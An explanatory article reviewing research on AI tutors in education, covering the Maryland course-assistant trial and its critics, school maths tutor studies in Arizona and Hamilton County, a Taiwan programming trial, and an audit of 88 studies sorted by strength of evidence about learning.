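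In 2024 Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, called AI tutoring the biggest positive transformation education had ever seen, but by April 2026 he was saying that it had been a non-event for many students (Cardoso-Silva, 2026, *Do AI course tutors scaffold learning or smooth away the struggle?*). Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, was designed to be Socratic, so its developers had followed much of the advice on good tutoring. The Tennessee result doesn't show that the advice was wrong, because a tutor can't teach students who don't talk to it.

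A trial at the University of Maryland is much harder to interpret. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose which of them would add the university's AI study assistant to their course sites. The assistant used GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor selected.

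Among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Recorded participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to university as for other students.

Across all the courses, the effect on grades was −0.29 standard deviations and only marginally significant. The abstract of the later working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, reports the −0.37 but not the −0.29.

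Few students used the assistant, which casts doubt on whether it caused these effects. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those had only one session. Most of the use was in one or two science courses. Bartanen argues that a tool with so few users should have had almost no effect on the average grade.

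A short calculation supports this objection. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, and 15% did, a drop of 0.37 in the average would require a drop of about 2.5 standard deviations for each user:

0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5

That would move a student from the middle of the class to roughly the bottom 1%. A chatbot could not plausibly do this, especially to students who tried it only once.

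So either the assistant affected students who never opened it, or something else differed between the groups. Liu and colleagues say that readers must consider the wider use of AI at the university, and students had other chatbots. An official AI tool might have encouraged them to use ChatGPT more freely, for example, though this is a guess.

Chance seems at least as likely an explanation. The researchers randomised only 30 instructors, so a few strict graders in one group could move the average considerably. Instructors also decide how many quizzes and discussions to put online, so a fall in recorded participation might partly reflect how they ran their courses. A common exam, marked by people who didn't know which students had the assistant, would have been better evidence than course grades.

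The trial also provides little evidence about tutoring. Instructors could choose a tutoring mode that guided students towards an answer, but direct answers were the default, and only two instructors had the tutoring mode on at the end of term. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, while only 11% involved practice or test preparation and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

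The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, told Inside Higher Ed that "we don't have clear findings from the study" (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). The university has not yet made the assistant more widely available.

Teachers may strongly influence whether students use a tutor. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes a second study by Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial. It followed 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona whose schools had a maths tutor called Goblins during the 2025–26 school year. Teachers chose the problems and which students should do them. The tutor then helped by text, on a shared whiteboard or aloud, through a cartoon version of the teacher.

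Half of the students solved at least two problems a week using Goblins. That is unusually high for educational software, since as a rule of thumb only about 5% of students use a product as its makers recommend. However, only 6% of students used Goblins for half an hour a week, so on this stricter measure it did no better than other educational software.

The students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who solved fewer. This wasn't a randomised trial, and students who do their assigned maths every week may well have scored higher even without a tutor. The study is more useful as evidence that students will use a tutor when their teacher sets the work.

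### The practice around the tutor

A tutor can choose the next problem as well as reply to the student, as the outer loop did in older tutoring systems. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung et al., 2026) tested this in an optional programming course for high-school students in Taiwan. Two of the researchers, Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, also led the Turkish trial.

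Adak and colleagues report a five-month trial in which every student had the same AI tutor. One group received problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard, while software adjusted the difficulty for the other group based on each student's progress. The students with personalised problems did better on a final exam that they took without help.

Both groups had the same tutor, so the better result must have come from the choice of problems, not the tutor's manner. That makes this one of the cleaner comparisons available, and the exam came at the end of a long course instead of a single lesson. But according to The Hechinger Report, many of the students were highly motivated volunteers with well-educated parents and some coding experience. Students who are behind at school might not persist with harder problems.

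In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) studied a less select group of more than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County Schools, an American district. All used NUMI, a maths practice platform. The researchers randomly varied whether students got help from a language model or only the platform's ordinary support, and whether they had to show mastery by getting three questions right in a row. A test one week later covered both material they had practised and material they hadn't.

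With the AI help, students who had made a mistake were more likely to get the next attempt right and needed fewer attempts to recover. They also spent longer on each question and completed fewer questions, which may be a reasonable tradeoff for learning more from each mistake.

A week later, the benefit had mostly faded. The mastery rule alone raised the number of students who got three correct answers in a row but didn't improve their later scores. The group with both the AI help and the mastery rule had the most promising results, but its gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material the students had practised. A large effect would probably have been detected, since the trial had more than 6,000 students.

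This trial shows most directly the risk of judging tutors by what happens during a session. A reward based on the student's next answer, like the one Scarlatos and colleagues used, would have scored the AI help highly, but the results of a test a week later were much less favorable. The researchers conclude that AI tutoring can add something to ordinary practice software, but only within a structure that makes students work through their mistakes.

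### How few studies measure learning

Trials like these are a small part of the research on AI tutors. In October 2026, Adak and colleagues sorted the 88 studies in their audit by the strongest claim about learners each could support.

| Level | Strongest evidence in the study | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A component works, or the tutor produces suitable replies | 12 |
| 2 | The tutoring is of good quality | 49 |
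| 3 | The student behaves differently or does better on the task | 17 |
| 4 | Real students learn more | 9 |
| 5 | Learning transfers to new material or lasts after a delay | 1 |

Only ten studies measured learning in real students, and only one of them tested transfer or delayed retention. Most of the others assessed only the quality of the teaching, which researchers can judge from a transcript. Adak and colleagues warn against reading these counts as failure rates, because research on simulated students or automatic grading may not need a trial.

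A fairer comparison is limited to the 62 studies whose tutors followed an explicit teaching strategy. Ten of these (16%) measured human learning, and the other 52 offered no direct evidence that students learned from the tutor.

The levels rank studies by the claims they can support, not by how well the researchers carried them out. A careful expert review of transcripts could be better research than a trial with a weak comparison group. The Maryland trial, which appeared too late for the audit, measured the grades of more than 2,000 real students, yet a developer can learn less from it about designing a tutor than from a small experiment that changed one instruction.

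Adak and colleagues conclude that these tutors can teach, but only under some conditions. Several controlled trials, including those at Harvard and in Taiwan, found gains, but these depended on how the tutoring was structured, whether students engaged with it, what the researchers compared it with and when they tested students. One tutor in the audit, Ruffle&Riley, made students more engaged but gave them no significant short-term advantage over reading.

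The researchers also did not average the trials into a single effect, because a test straight after a lesson and a test on unfamiliar material a month later measure different things. Their top level groups transfer and delayed retention together, so the one study that reached it may have tested only one of them.
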